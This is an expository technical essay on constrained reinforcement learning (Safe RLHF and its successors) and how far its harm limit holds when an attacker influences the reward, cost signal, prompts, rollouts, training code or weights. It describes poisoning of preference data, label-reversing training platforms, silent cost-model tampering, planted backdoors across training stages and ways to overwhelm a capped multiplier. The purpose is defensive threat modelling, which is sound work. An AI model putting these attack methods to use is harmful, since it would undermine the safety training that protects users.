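# Constrained reinforcement learning for language model safety when an attacker influences the reward

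## How constrained reinforcement learning is used to make a language model safe

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate quantity, the cost, below a limit. With language models, the reward usually scores how helpful a response is, and the cost scores how harmful it is. A developer can then state a safety requirement as a number and train the model to be as helpful as possible while meeting it. This is useful to study for security because the requirement is separate from the reward, so the limit on harm might still hold if somebody else supplies the reward or tampers with it. Whether it does depends on how the parts of the training system interact, and most of those parts come from ordinary training on human feedback.

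### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and so assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model being trained, called the policy and written $\pi$, generates responses called rollouts, and a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward. Training tries to raise the reward by updating the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

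Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so the scores have to come from people, and people are too slow to score every rollout. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by training a second model to predict their judgements. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, lay out the usual procedure:

- The developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good example answers.
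- Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these preference pairs the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains the policy to raise that number.

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the annotators' choices to the numbers. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

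$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and zero has no meaning on this scale. This doesn't matter when the aim is only to increase the reward. But a limit needs a fixed point to measure from, so the cost model described below has an extra term to provide one.

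Training does not raise the reward at any price. It also charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, the version of the model from before this round of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a statistical distance. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write that the KL penalty preserves the quality of the language and guards against over-optimisation, where the policy drifts towards responses that score well with an imperfect reward model without being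 good.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is the reference model, reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If one response's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the gap is $10\beta$, the factor is about 22,000. So the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but a large enough reward can still make the policy likely to give a response that the reference model would almost never have given.

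### Adding a limit on cost

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The policy must maximise its expected total reward, and it may do so only among policies whose expected total cost stays within every limit. With a single cost $c$ and a budget $d$, the problem reads

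$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ the expected cost. In the general definition both are sums over time, with a discount factor that makes later steps count for less.

Text fits this description in two ways. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, treat each token as a separate action: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. An end marker closes the episode. Most work on language models takes a coarser view, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, after which the episode is over. The sums over time then shrink to one reward and one cost per response, and discounting and state changes drop out. (Strictly speaking, what is left is a one-step problem known as a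 contextual bandit, but the literature keeps the CMDP name.)

The coarser view suits annotators, who judge finished answers. It also means the budget covers single responses and does not account for harm that builds up over a conversation.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say in *Safe RLHF* that they were the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Later methods either build on their set-up or compete with it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats their objective as the standard one and reuses their reward and cost models.

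Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. When a question is dangerous, a thorough answer is more useful than a refusal but less safe. Annotators who have to pick the better response overall must decide on their own how to weigh the two. Safe RLHF instead collects a separate judgement for each, following a procedure from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset by an overlapping team. Annotators first check a prompt and its response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and mark the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank several responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

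People find it hard to compare responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues report that, in the larger version of their dataset, annotators agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, not far above chance for a two-way choice. They agreed 81.68% of the time when labelling responses as safe or unsafe. Separating the judgements seems to help a little. Dai and colleagues found agreement of 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, against 61.65% when they asked for a single overall preference.

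The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model $C$, which takes a prompt and a response and estimates harm. Its loss (the quantity that training makes small) has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)\big].$$

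Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The part with the difference is Bradley-Terry again and ranks the responses. The part with $s$ sets the zero point. If a response is labelled harmful, a cost of $+3$ adds about 0.05 to the loss and a cost of $-3$ adds about 3.05, so training pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below. Dai and colleagues interpret this part as a comparison too, between each labelled response and an imaginary one with cost zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Both parts matter in practice, since training reduced harm much less when they used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost.

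They ran the whole pipeline three times and trained new reward and cost models each time. Their accuracy on test data was as follows.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordering pairs by helpfulness | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model, ordering pairs by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, classifying responses as safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

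The drop in the bottom row coincides with a change in the data. From round two onwards, the researchers added prompts they had written to break the latest model. Such prompts may well be harder to classify, though the paper does not isolate the cause of the drop. By round three, the cost model put about 14 responses in 100 on the wrong side of zero. Safe RLHF applies its constraint to the cost model's output, so the cost model's mistakes affect which responses training treats as safe.

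### From a limit on every response to a price on harm

Dai and colleagues first write their aim in a strict form: maximise expected reward, provided that every response the policy might give has a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no practical way to guarantee this, because a language model gives some probability to an enormous number of responses. They therefore limit the average instead, which gives the problem $J_C(\pi) \le d$ from above. (Their own $d$ has the opposite sign: they add it to the average cost and require the total to be at most zero, so the limit on the average is $-d$.)

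To solve the problem they use the Lagrangian method, which turns a limit into a price. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)\big].$$

The basic idea is:

- If the average cost is above the budget, the bracket on the right is positive, and the maximisation over $\lambda$ makes the penalty as large as it likes. No policy that breaks the limit can be a solution.
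- If the average cost is below the budget, the best choice is $\lambda = 0$ and the penalty vanishes.
- For any fixed $\lambda$, the policy is simply doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$.

Training alternates between updating the policy to raise $r - \lambda c$ and adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if a running average of the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights in place of the adjusted multiplier, and none did as well.

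With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given multiplier has the same form as before. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it:

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big).$$

As a toy example, suppose a dangerous question has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and let $\beta = 1$. A full answer has reward 3 and cost 2. A refusal has reward 1 and cost $-2$. With $\lambda = 0$, the best policy gives the full answer 88% of the time, and the average cost is about 1.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two responses are equally likely and the average cost is zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the full answer falls to 12% and the average cost to about $-1.5$. A budget of zero therefore leads to a multiplier of 0.5, and the policy still gives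 the harmful answer half the time, because the negative cost of the refusals offsets its cost in the average. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers has to set a lower budget.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that, in general, the average cost of the best policy never rises as the multiplier grows. They also assume that some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget, a condition that recurs throughout this literature. The slack is how far the average cost of the safest available policy falls below the budget. If there is some slack, the min-max problem and the original constrained problem have the same best value. Du and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for language models, because a model that refuses harmful questions would meet it.

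The theory describes the policy that a perfect optimiser would end up with. A real training run approaches that policy from outside the feasible set, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

Safe RLHF departs from the tidy version in one detail that will matter when the reward is hostile. Dai and colleagues divide the training signal by $1 + \lambda$, and they put half of the KL penalty with the reward and half with the cost. Work through the algebra and the policy is maximising

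$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1 + \lambda}$$

minus a KL penalty whose weight stays at $\beta/2$ for every value of $\lambda$. As the multiplier rises, the reward's share of the signal shrinks: at $\lambda = 9$ it is a tenth, and the cost has the other nine.

### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from Meta's first LLaMA generation, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses, had annotators label them, trained the reward and cost models, and then ran the constrained training. They began rounds two and three by trying to get harmful responses from the current model, and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt pool.

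Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set to be harmful. After round three, the figure was 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons, human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points (Elo is the chess rating system) above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, so the model did not become safer by refusing everything.

These are good results for a model that is now very old. The researchers used their own evaluation set, which included a tenth of the prompts from each attempt to break the model. The attackers only wrote prompts, and did not tamper with the labels, the reward or the training run.

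### How the method has changed since

Much of the later work tries to make the same trade-off with less computation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, so a developer can fit the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model or any rollouts. Liu and colleagues made an early constrained version, which still needed trained reward and cost models to re-sort the pairs according to $r - \lambda c$. Du and colleagues dropped the reward model. They train one policy on helpfulness pairs, use its probabilities in place of the reward, and train a second policy on the harmlessness pairs. They also prove bounds on how far the result can exceed the budget, which shrink as the data improve in coverage and quantity. However, the older round-three model from Safe RLHF scored better than theirs on the Safe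 RLHF test set. According to Du and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 how to compute the best multiplier from an explicit formula before training the policy.

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Chittepu and colleagues estimate one multiplier, $\lambda$, from a small set of prompts, have the frozen model write several responses to each new prompt, and keep the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. This beat the other methods they tried that need no retraining, but Safe RLHF again had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues learn a safe region for the model's internal activations and push the activations back whenever they are about to leave it.

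Researchers who still retrain models have moved the constraint into newer algorithms and added checks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models and runs a statistical safety test on the trained policy. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) adapts the Lagrangian method to GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against one another. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) uses GRPO to train a small model that reads images as well as text, with one budget for harmful assistance and another for needless refusals. After Han corrected the scores that the multipliers relied on, the model responded harmfully to 4.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% without a budget.

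### An honest reward

All of these methods assume that the reward comes from a sincere attempt to measure helpfulness, even if it is noisy or based on too little data. To help ensure this, Dai and colleagues selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates, and their own team checked at least a tenth of every batch of labels. Du and colleagues assume in their bounds that the preference pairs reflect a true underlying reward. Dai and colleagues do warn in their ethics statement about one kind of abuse, in which a bad actor could use their released data to fine-tune a model with the objectives reversed.

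An adversarial reward is one chosen wholly or partly by someone who wants the trained model to cause harm. The defender is the party that wants the constraint to hold, usually the developer or a company that sells training as a service. The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ does not include the reward, so it may still limit harm when the reward is adversarial. But training pushes the policy toward the highest $r - \lambda c$, and the attacker influences $r$. This raises the questions of how much of the limit on harm remains and what the defender must control to keep it.

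## Listing who controls each part of training

Whether a limit on harm survives an attack depends on what the attacker can reach. Anyone who sets up constrained training, or judges a claim that it is safe, should therefore start by listing who controls each part of the system. Security researchers already do this for machine learning in general. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life they occur in and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a presentation on NIST's website, Vassilev lists four capabilities: control of the training data, the model, or the source code, and the ability to query the model.

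For constrained training, the list needs to separate the reward from the cost signal. Both can come from the training data, but an attacker who can influence only the reward is in a much weaker position than one who can influence both. The list should cover six parts: the reward, the cost signal, the prompts, the rollouts, the loss (including its multiplier), and the final weights.

### What an attacker can do with each part

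An attacker who controls the reward decides which responses training favours. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in a thousand tries, and all its other responses have equal rewards. For the best KL-penalised policy to give the harmful response half the time, the attacker must set its reward about $6.9\beta$ above the rest, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A constraint can counteract this if the cost function scores the harmful response correctly, because the multiplier can rise until the cost outweighs the extra reward.

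Someone who writes the reward function can give any response any score, while someone who works through preference data has less control. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse how many invented preference pairs an attacker must add to force a chosen policy on the learner, assuming the attacker knows both the training algorithm and the reference model. With a KL penalty, the number depends on $\beta$ and on how far the chosen policy is from the reference model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) consider a weaker attacker, who can only reverse judgements in a fixed dataset, known as label flips. A dishonest annotator can do roughly the same, because annotators usually judge responses that somebody else has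 collected.

An attacker who controls the cost signal can disable the constraint without anyone noticing. In the earlier toy example, the full answer to a dangerous question had a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of $-2$. If the attacker gets the cost model to score the full answer at $-2$ as well, the measured average cost is $-2$ whatever the policy does, and the developer's records would show the constraint met by a wide margin. The multiplier falls towards zero, and the policy ends up giving the full answer about 88% of the time.

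Prompts matter because the budget applies to the average cost over all training prompts. Suppose a third of them are dangerous questions, which the policy answers in full at a cost of 2 each, and the rest are innocent questions with answers that cost $-2$ each. The average is about $-0.7$, which is within a budget of zero even though the policy helps with every dangerous request. An attacker who chooses the prompts can also leave out a kind of danger, so that the constraint never acts on it. Dai and colleagues used the same pool of prompts for collecting preferences and for reinforcement learning, so anyone who could add to that pool would also influence the cost model.

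An attacker can do damage without tampering with the reward, by supplying some of the rollouts. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied decentralised training, where several participants generate responses and share them. Everyone used the same reward function, which mainly checked whether the final answer was correct and properly formatted. A quarter of the participants were malicious and shared correct solutions that also contained unwanted content. Within about 40 training iterations, the honest participants' models were adding an irrelevant phrase to almost every response. In another experiment, more than half of the programs those models wrote used a code library that the attacker might own.

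The attack works because the algorithm gives each response a single score and applies it to every token, so the unwanted part gets the same credit as the correct part. A cost model would help only if it recognised the unwanted part as harmful. The main experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter models and no KL penalty, though Blagoev and colleagues report that the attack also succeeds on larger models. Their two filters stopped every attack except one that made correct responses needlessly long.

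Someone who can change the code that implements the loss and the multiplier can hold $\lambda$ at zero, which turns the run back into ordinary RLHF, or reverse the sign of the cost so that training rewards harmful outputs. Checking the labels would not reveal either change. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) counts changes to third-party libraries, especially open-source ones, as control of the source code. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, cite more than 8 million downloads for one such library, TRL, which is used for RLHF.

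Finally, the constraint acts only during training, so whoever holds the weights can train the model again without it. This can also happen within a developer's own pipeline, where each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested attacks that spanned two stages of ordinary training, with no cost constraint. They planted a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger) in the fine-tuning examples, and clean reinforcement learning afterwards seemed to remove it. Poisoning only the reward model's preference data also had little effect. When they did both, the backdoor worked. They call this the single-attacker illusion, because each attack looks negligible when tested alone. A defender should therefore go through the six parts for every stage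 of training and consider what an attacker could do by controlling several at once.

### Five settings

The table applies the list to five situations. "Yes" means the attacker can control the part, and "partly" means the attacker can alter some of the data behind it.

| Setting | Reward | Cost signal | Prompts | Rollouts | Loss and multiplier | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned helpfulness labels, clean safety labels | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
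| Annotators who supply both kinds of label | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Compromised training platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training service whose customer supplies the reward | Yes | No, if the provider computes it | Yes | No | No | No, if the provider does not release them |
| Released weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the attacker reaches only the helpfulness labels, the defender can still trust the cost and enforce a limit on it. The theory of constrained training is most useful in this case. The "no" under prompts assumes that the developer writes or selects them, but some companies collect preferences from their own users. Entezami and Naseh describe earlier work in which malicious users influenced the reward model through the wording of their prompts.

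When the training platform is compromised, the defender is the platform's user. Entezami and Naseh imagine a user who brings clean preference data to make a model less hateful. The platform's author, or someone who has altered an open-source platform, has added code that finds the relevant examples and reverses their labels before the reward model trains on them. Entezami and Naseh tested only this attack, and only on ordinary RLHF. The table has "yes" in every column because the same software runs the rest of the training, so the attacker could interfere anywhere.

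In a commercial training service, the roles are reversed, so the provider is the defender and the customer may be the attacker. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes who controls what in one such service. The customer supplies the prompts and scores the responses. The provider generates the rollouts, updates the policy and stores the trained model on its own servers, and the customer uses the model through the provider's API. This set-up has no separate cost, so the provider would have to add one to impose a constraint. It would then control four of the six parts, as long as customers could not download the trained weights, but the customer would still choose the prompts over which the cost is averaged.

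Huang and colleagues suggest that their account might extend to models with openly available weights, but they don't pursue it. Someone who downloads the weights can choose a new reward, write new prompts and run any training code, and has no reason to include a cost. This leaves the defender worse off, because nobody enforces the original constraint during retraining. The constraint can still affect how the model behaves at first, and perhaps how much retraining it takes to make the model harmful.

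### Two signals from one annotation process

An attacker who can poison the helpfulness labels but not the safety labels is convenient to analyse but may be uncommon in practice. In Safe RLHF, the standard example of constrained training for language models, the same annotators judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, on the same question-answer pairs. One outside firm recruited and trained them and assigned their work. A dishonest annotator or manager at the firm could therefore have influenced both the reward and the cost.

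Dai and colleagues checked a sample of each batch of labels and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. They thought full agreement was unrealistic and too expensive, and that aiming for it might add their own biases. But a threshold below 100% can also let dishonest labels through. If somebody had reversed 8% of the labels in an otherwise perfect batch, the expected agreement would be 92%, and the batch would probably pass.

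The reward model and the cost model also both started as copies of the same pre-trained LLaMA-7B model and learnt from responses to the same prompts. Anyone who tampered with that base model or with the prompts could have affected both, even though $r$ and $c$ are separate functions in the equations. A developer who wants to treat the cost as trusted needs to show that the safety labels come from people and tools that an attacker on the helpfulness side cannot reach.

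It is hard to know how often attackers get into an annotation workforce. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers poisoned preferences in image generation, reports that developers crowdsource preference data on a large scale, but it only assumes that attackers have access to the crowdworkers.

### How an adversarial reward differs from reward hacking

Training can also go wrong when everyone is honest, because it optimises a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, such as a reward model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

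Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking should also include a criterion for a reasonable proxy. Training a model on the true reward with its sign reversed lowers the true reward, but they would not call this reward hacking, because the reversed reward was never a good proxy. They require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, such as the reference model. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. They also prove that penalising departures from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty must be larger when the correlation is weaker. This guarantee does not apply if an attacker supplies a reward with no positive correlation.

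However, an adversarial reward can meet their definition of a proxy. The correlation mostly reflects responses that the base policy commonly gives, so a reward could track helpfulness on those and still favour harmful responses that the base policy almost never gives. The optimisation problem would then look the same as if the reward were flawed by mistake. Huang and colleagues consider a training service where a customer may supply a harmful reward deliberately or by accident, and the provider receives only the scores.

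An attacker can react to what the defender does. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared attackers who alter each reward by a limited amount. If the limit is low enough, no attack can succeed. Above a higher threshold, an attacker who watches the learner and adjusts can force a chosen policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while one who ignores the learner's progress needs exponentially many. These results hold under certain mathematical conditions and concern general reinforcement learning, so they don't give the number of steps needed to attack a language model.

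A defence tuned to a fixed attack can look better than it is. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice, on simple one-step choice problems. In one set of runs, a defence trained against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of about 14 against those attackers and about 40 to 45 against adaptive ones.

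An attacker may also be able to choose the prompts. Safe RLHF's third-round cost model misclassified about 14% of responses, and during honest training the policy may come across some of these mistakes by chance. An attacker who knew which kinds of prompts the cost model handled badly could fill the training run with them, and the error rate on those prompts could be far above 14%. Laidlaw and colleagues note that constrained reinforcement learning can prevent misbehaviour caused by a flawed reward, but moves the difficulty to specifying the constraints. It also makes mistakes in the cost more useful to an attacker.

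Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimises for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates adversarial Goodhart, where agents deliberately manipulate the measure, from three kinds that require no intent to manipulate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term for a policy that manipulates its own reward model, and suggests that the models in its experiments were too weak to do this. An adversarial reward instead comes from a person, who can plan around a test. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over before they manipulate the measure. If a customer can change the reward during a run, a clean result from the first few steps is weak evidence about the rest.

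## What the constraint guarantees when only the reward is adversarial

Suppose an attacker writes the entire reward function but controls nothing else. The defender computes the cost, chooses the prompts, generates the rollouts and runs the training code. The constraint then guarantees that an exact solution to the constrained problem stays within the cost budget, whatever reward the attacker writes. However, a larger reward makes the budget harder to enforce, and a training run that can't raise its Lagrange multiplier far enough will exceed it.

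### Why the reward cannot loosen the limit

The argument has three steps:

1. A policy is feasible if its average cost is within the budget, $J_C(\pi) \le d$. The average cost depends on the policy, the prompts and the cost function.
2. The reward does not enter that calculation, so the set of feasible policies is the same for every reward.
3. An exact solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty. A different reward can change which feasible policy wins, but it can't make an infeasible one win.

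A small example shows what the attacker can still do. Its figures, here and below, are the author's calculations, not experimental results. A dangerous prompt has two possible responses. A refusal has reward 0 and cost 0. A harmful answer has cost 1 and a reward $R$ that the attacker chooses. The average cost is then the probability of the harmful answer, so a budget of 0.05 allows that answer up to 5% of the time. The reference model gives it 1% of the time, and the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.1$.

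If $R = 0$, training leaves the harmful answer at 1%. As $R$ rises, the exact solution gives the harmful answer more often until it reaches 5%, and it stays at 5% even if $R$ is a million. The attacker can therefore use up the whole budget. If a defender set the budget at 5% because honest runs always came out near 1%, the attacker could cause five times the usual harm without violating the constraint. The defender should therefore set the budget at a level of harm they would accept from a model trained on a hostile reward.

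The guarantee also does not ensure that the model is useful. A model that answers every question with nonsense may satisfy the constraint, and an attacker can write a reward under which training selects it.

The argument relies on four conditions:

- The cost function is correct.
- The training prompts represent those the model will receive in use.
- At least one policy is feasible. Otherwise the problem has no solution, and the multiplier can rise for ever without meeting the budget.
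- The training finds the exact solution.

An attacker who controls only the reward can't affect the cost, the prompts or whether a feasible policy exists. But the attacker can make the exact solution much harder to find.

Some methods set the limit relative to the reference model, so the defender must protect that model too. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the trained model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a chosen margin. This removes the need for a fixed zero point, because any shift in the scores for a prompt affects both models equally and cancels out. However, the feasible set now depends on the reference model. If someone had poisoned an earlier stage of training so that the reference model gave harmful answers 30% of the time, a margin of one percentage point would let the trained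 model give them 29% of the time.

### Why the KL penalty is not enough

The KL penalty also limits what a reward can do, so a defender might hope to manage without a cost. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy shows why this fails. As before, $\pi^*_\lambda$ is the reference model reweighted by $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$. Let $Z_\lambda(x)$ be the number that divides the reweighted probabilities for a prompt $x$ so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for any policy $\pi$,

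$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\lambda).$$

Training maximises the left side. Only the last term on the right depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*_\lambda$.

In the example, let $p$ be the probability of the harmful answer. The formula becomes

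$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R - \lambda}{0.1}\right).$$

Without a cost term ($\lambda = 0$), a reward of $R = 1$ raises the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to just over 99.5%. The policy would stay within the 5% budget only if $R/\beta$ were at most $\ln(99/19)$, about 1.65, which for $\beta = 0.1$ means a reward of at most 0.165.

The defender could instead raise $\beta$ to about 0.61 for $R = 1$ or 6.1 for $R = 10$. But the KL penalty applies to every change in the policy, including useful ones, whereas a cost term penalises only the harmful answer. With $\beta = 6.1$, a helpful answer that scores a full point more than an unhelpful one gains only about 18% in relative odds, so training would achieve little.

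The KL penalty rules out a response completely only if the reference model gives it zero probability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) notes that language models always give each available token some probability. To make a response's probability zero, the defender would have to remove tokens or responses from the available set.

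Experiments without an attacker also show that the KL penalty doesn't enforce a limit on cost. Liu and colleagues compared several models built on Llama-2-7B. Their starting model had an average reward of 1.78 and an average cost of 10.63. Ordinary direct preference optimisation, which includes a KL penalty but no cost term, raised the average reward to 6.16 and the average cost to 12.45. Their constrained version with $\lambda = 0.4$ had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of $-0.58$, just within the budget of zero. Individual scores varied widely in all the models.

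### How large the multiplier has to be

In the example, the policy meets the budget exactly when $(R - \lambda)/0.1$ is about 1.65. The required multiplier is therefore

$$\lambda^* = R - 0.165,$$

or zero if $R$ is below 0.165. It is 0.835 for $R = 1$ and 9.835 for $R = 10$.

The general result is an upper bound on the required multiplier. Write $f(\pi)$ for the expected reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ for the best feasible policy, and $\bar\pi$ for a safe policy whose average cost is below the budget by the slack $\xi > 0$. Suppose that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same best value, a property called strong duality. Then

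$$f(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi}\big[f(\pi) - \lambda^*(J_C(\pi) - d)\big] \;\ge\; f(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi.$$

The inequality holds because the maximum is at least as high as the value for any particular policy, including $\bar\pi$. Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{f(\pi^*) - f(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) states this bound for CMDPs. The multiplier is the extra reward per unit of cost that the policy could earn if the budget were slightly looser. Each further unit of cost adds less reward than the one before, so the multiplier can't exceed the average extra reward per unit of additional cost that $\pi^*$ earns over $\bar\pi$.

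In the example, the safe policy always refuses and has a slack of 0.05. The bound is about $R - 0.062$, only 0.1 above the multiplier that the defender needs. In general, the bound grows as the slack shrinks. For a reward gap of 1, it is 20 with a slack of 0.05 and 1,000 with a slack of 0.001, so the defender may need a very large multiplier if the safest policy barely meets the budget.

An attacker can raise the required multiplier by making the reward larger. Without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the required multiplier by ten, because $10r - 10\lambda c$ ranks policies in the same order as $r - \lambda c$. With the penalty, the required multiplier can grow slightly faster. In the example it rises from 0.835 to 9.835, a factor of nearly 12, because the KL penalty offsets the same 0.165 of the reward in both cases.

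This is a problem for training code that caps the multiplier. The table shows what happens in the example with a cap of 5.

| Reward $R$ for the harmful answer | Harm with no cost term | Multiplier needed | Upper bound on the multiplier | Harm with the multiplier capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0 | 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 99.55% | 0.835 | 0.938 | 5% |
| 5.5 | Almost 100% | 5.335 | 5.438 | 60% |
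| 10 | Almost 100% | 9.835 | 9.938 | Almost 100% |

The cap makes no difference until $R$ passes 5.165, but by $R = 6$ the policy gives the harmful answer more than 99.5% of the time. A test with rewards up to 5 would miss this failure. The feasible-set argument still holds, but training with a capped multiplier no longer solves the constrained problem. It maximises $r - 5c$, and at $R = 10$ the harmful answer scores 5 while the refusal scores 0.

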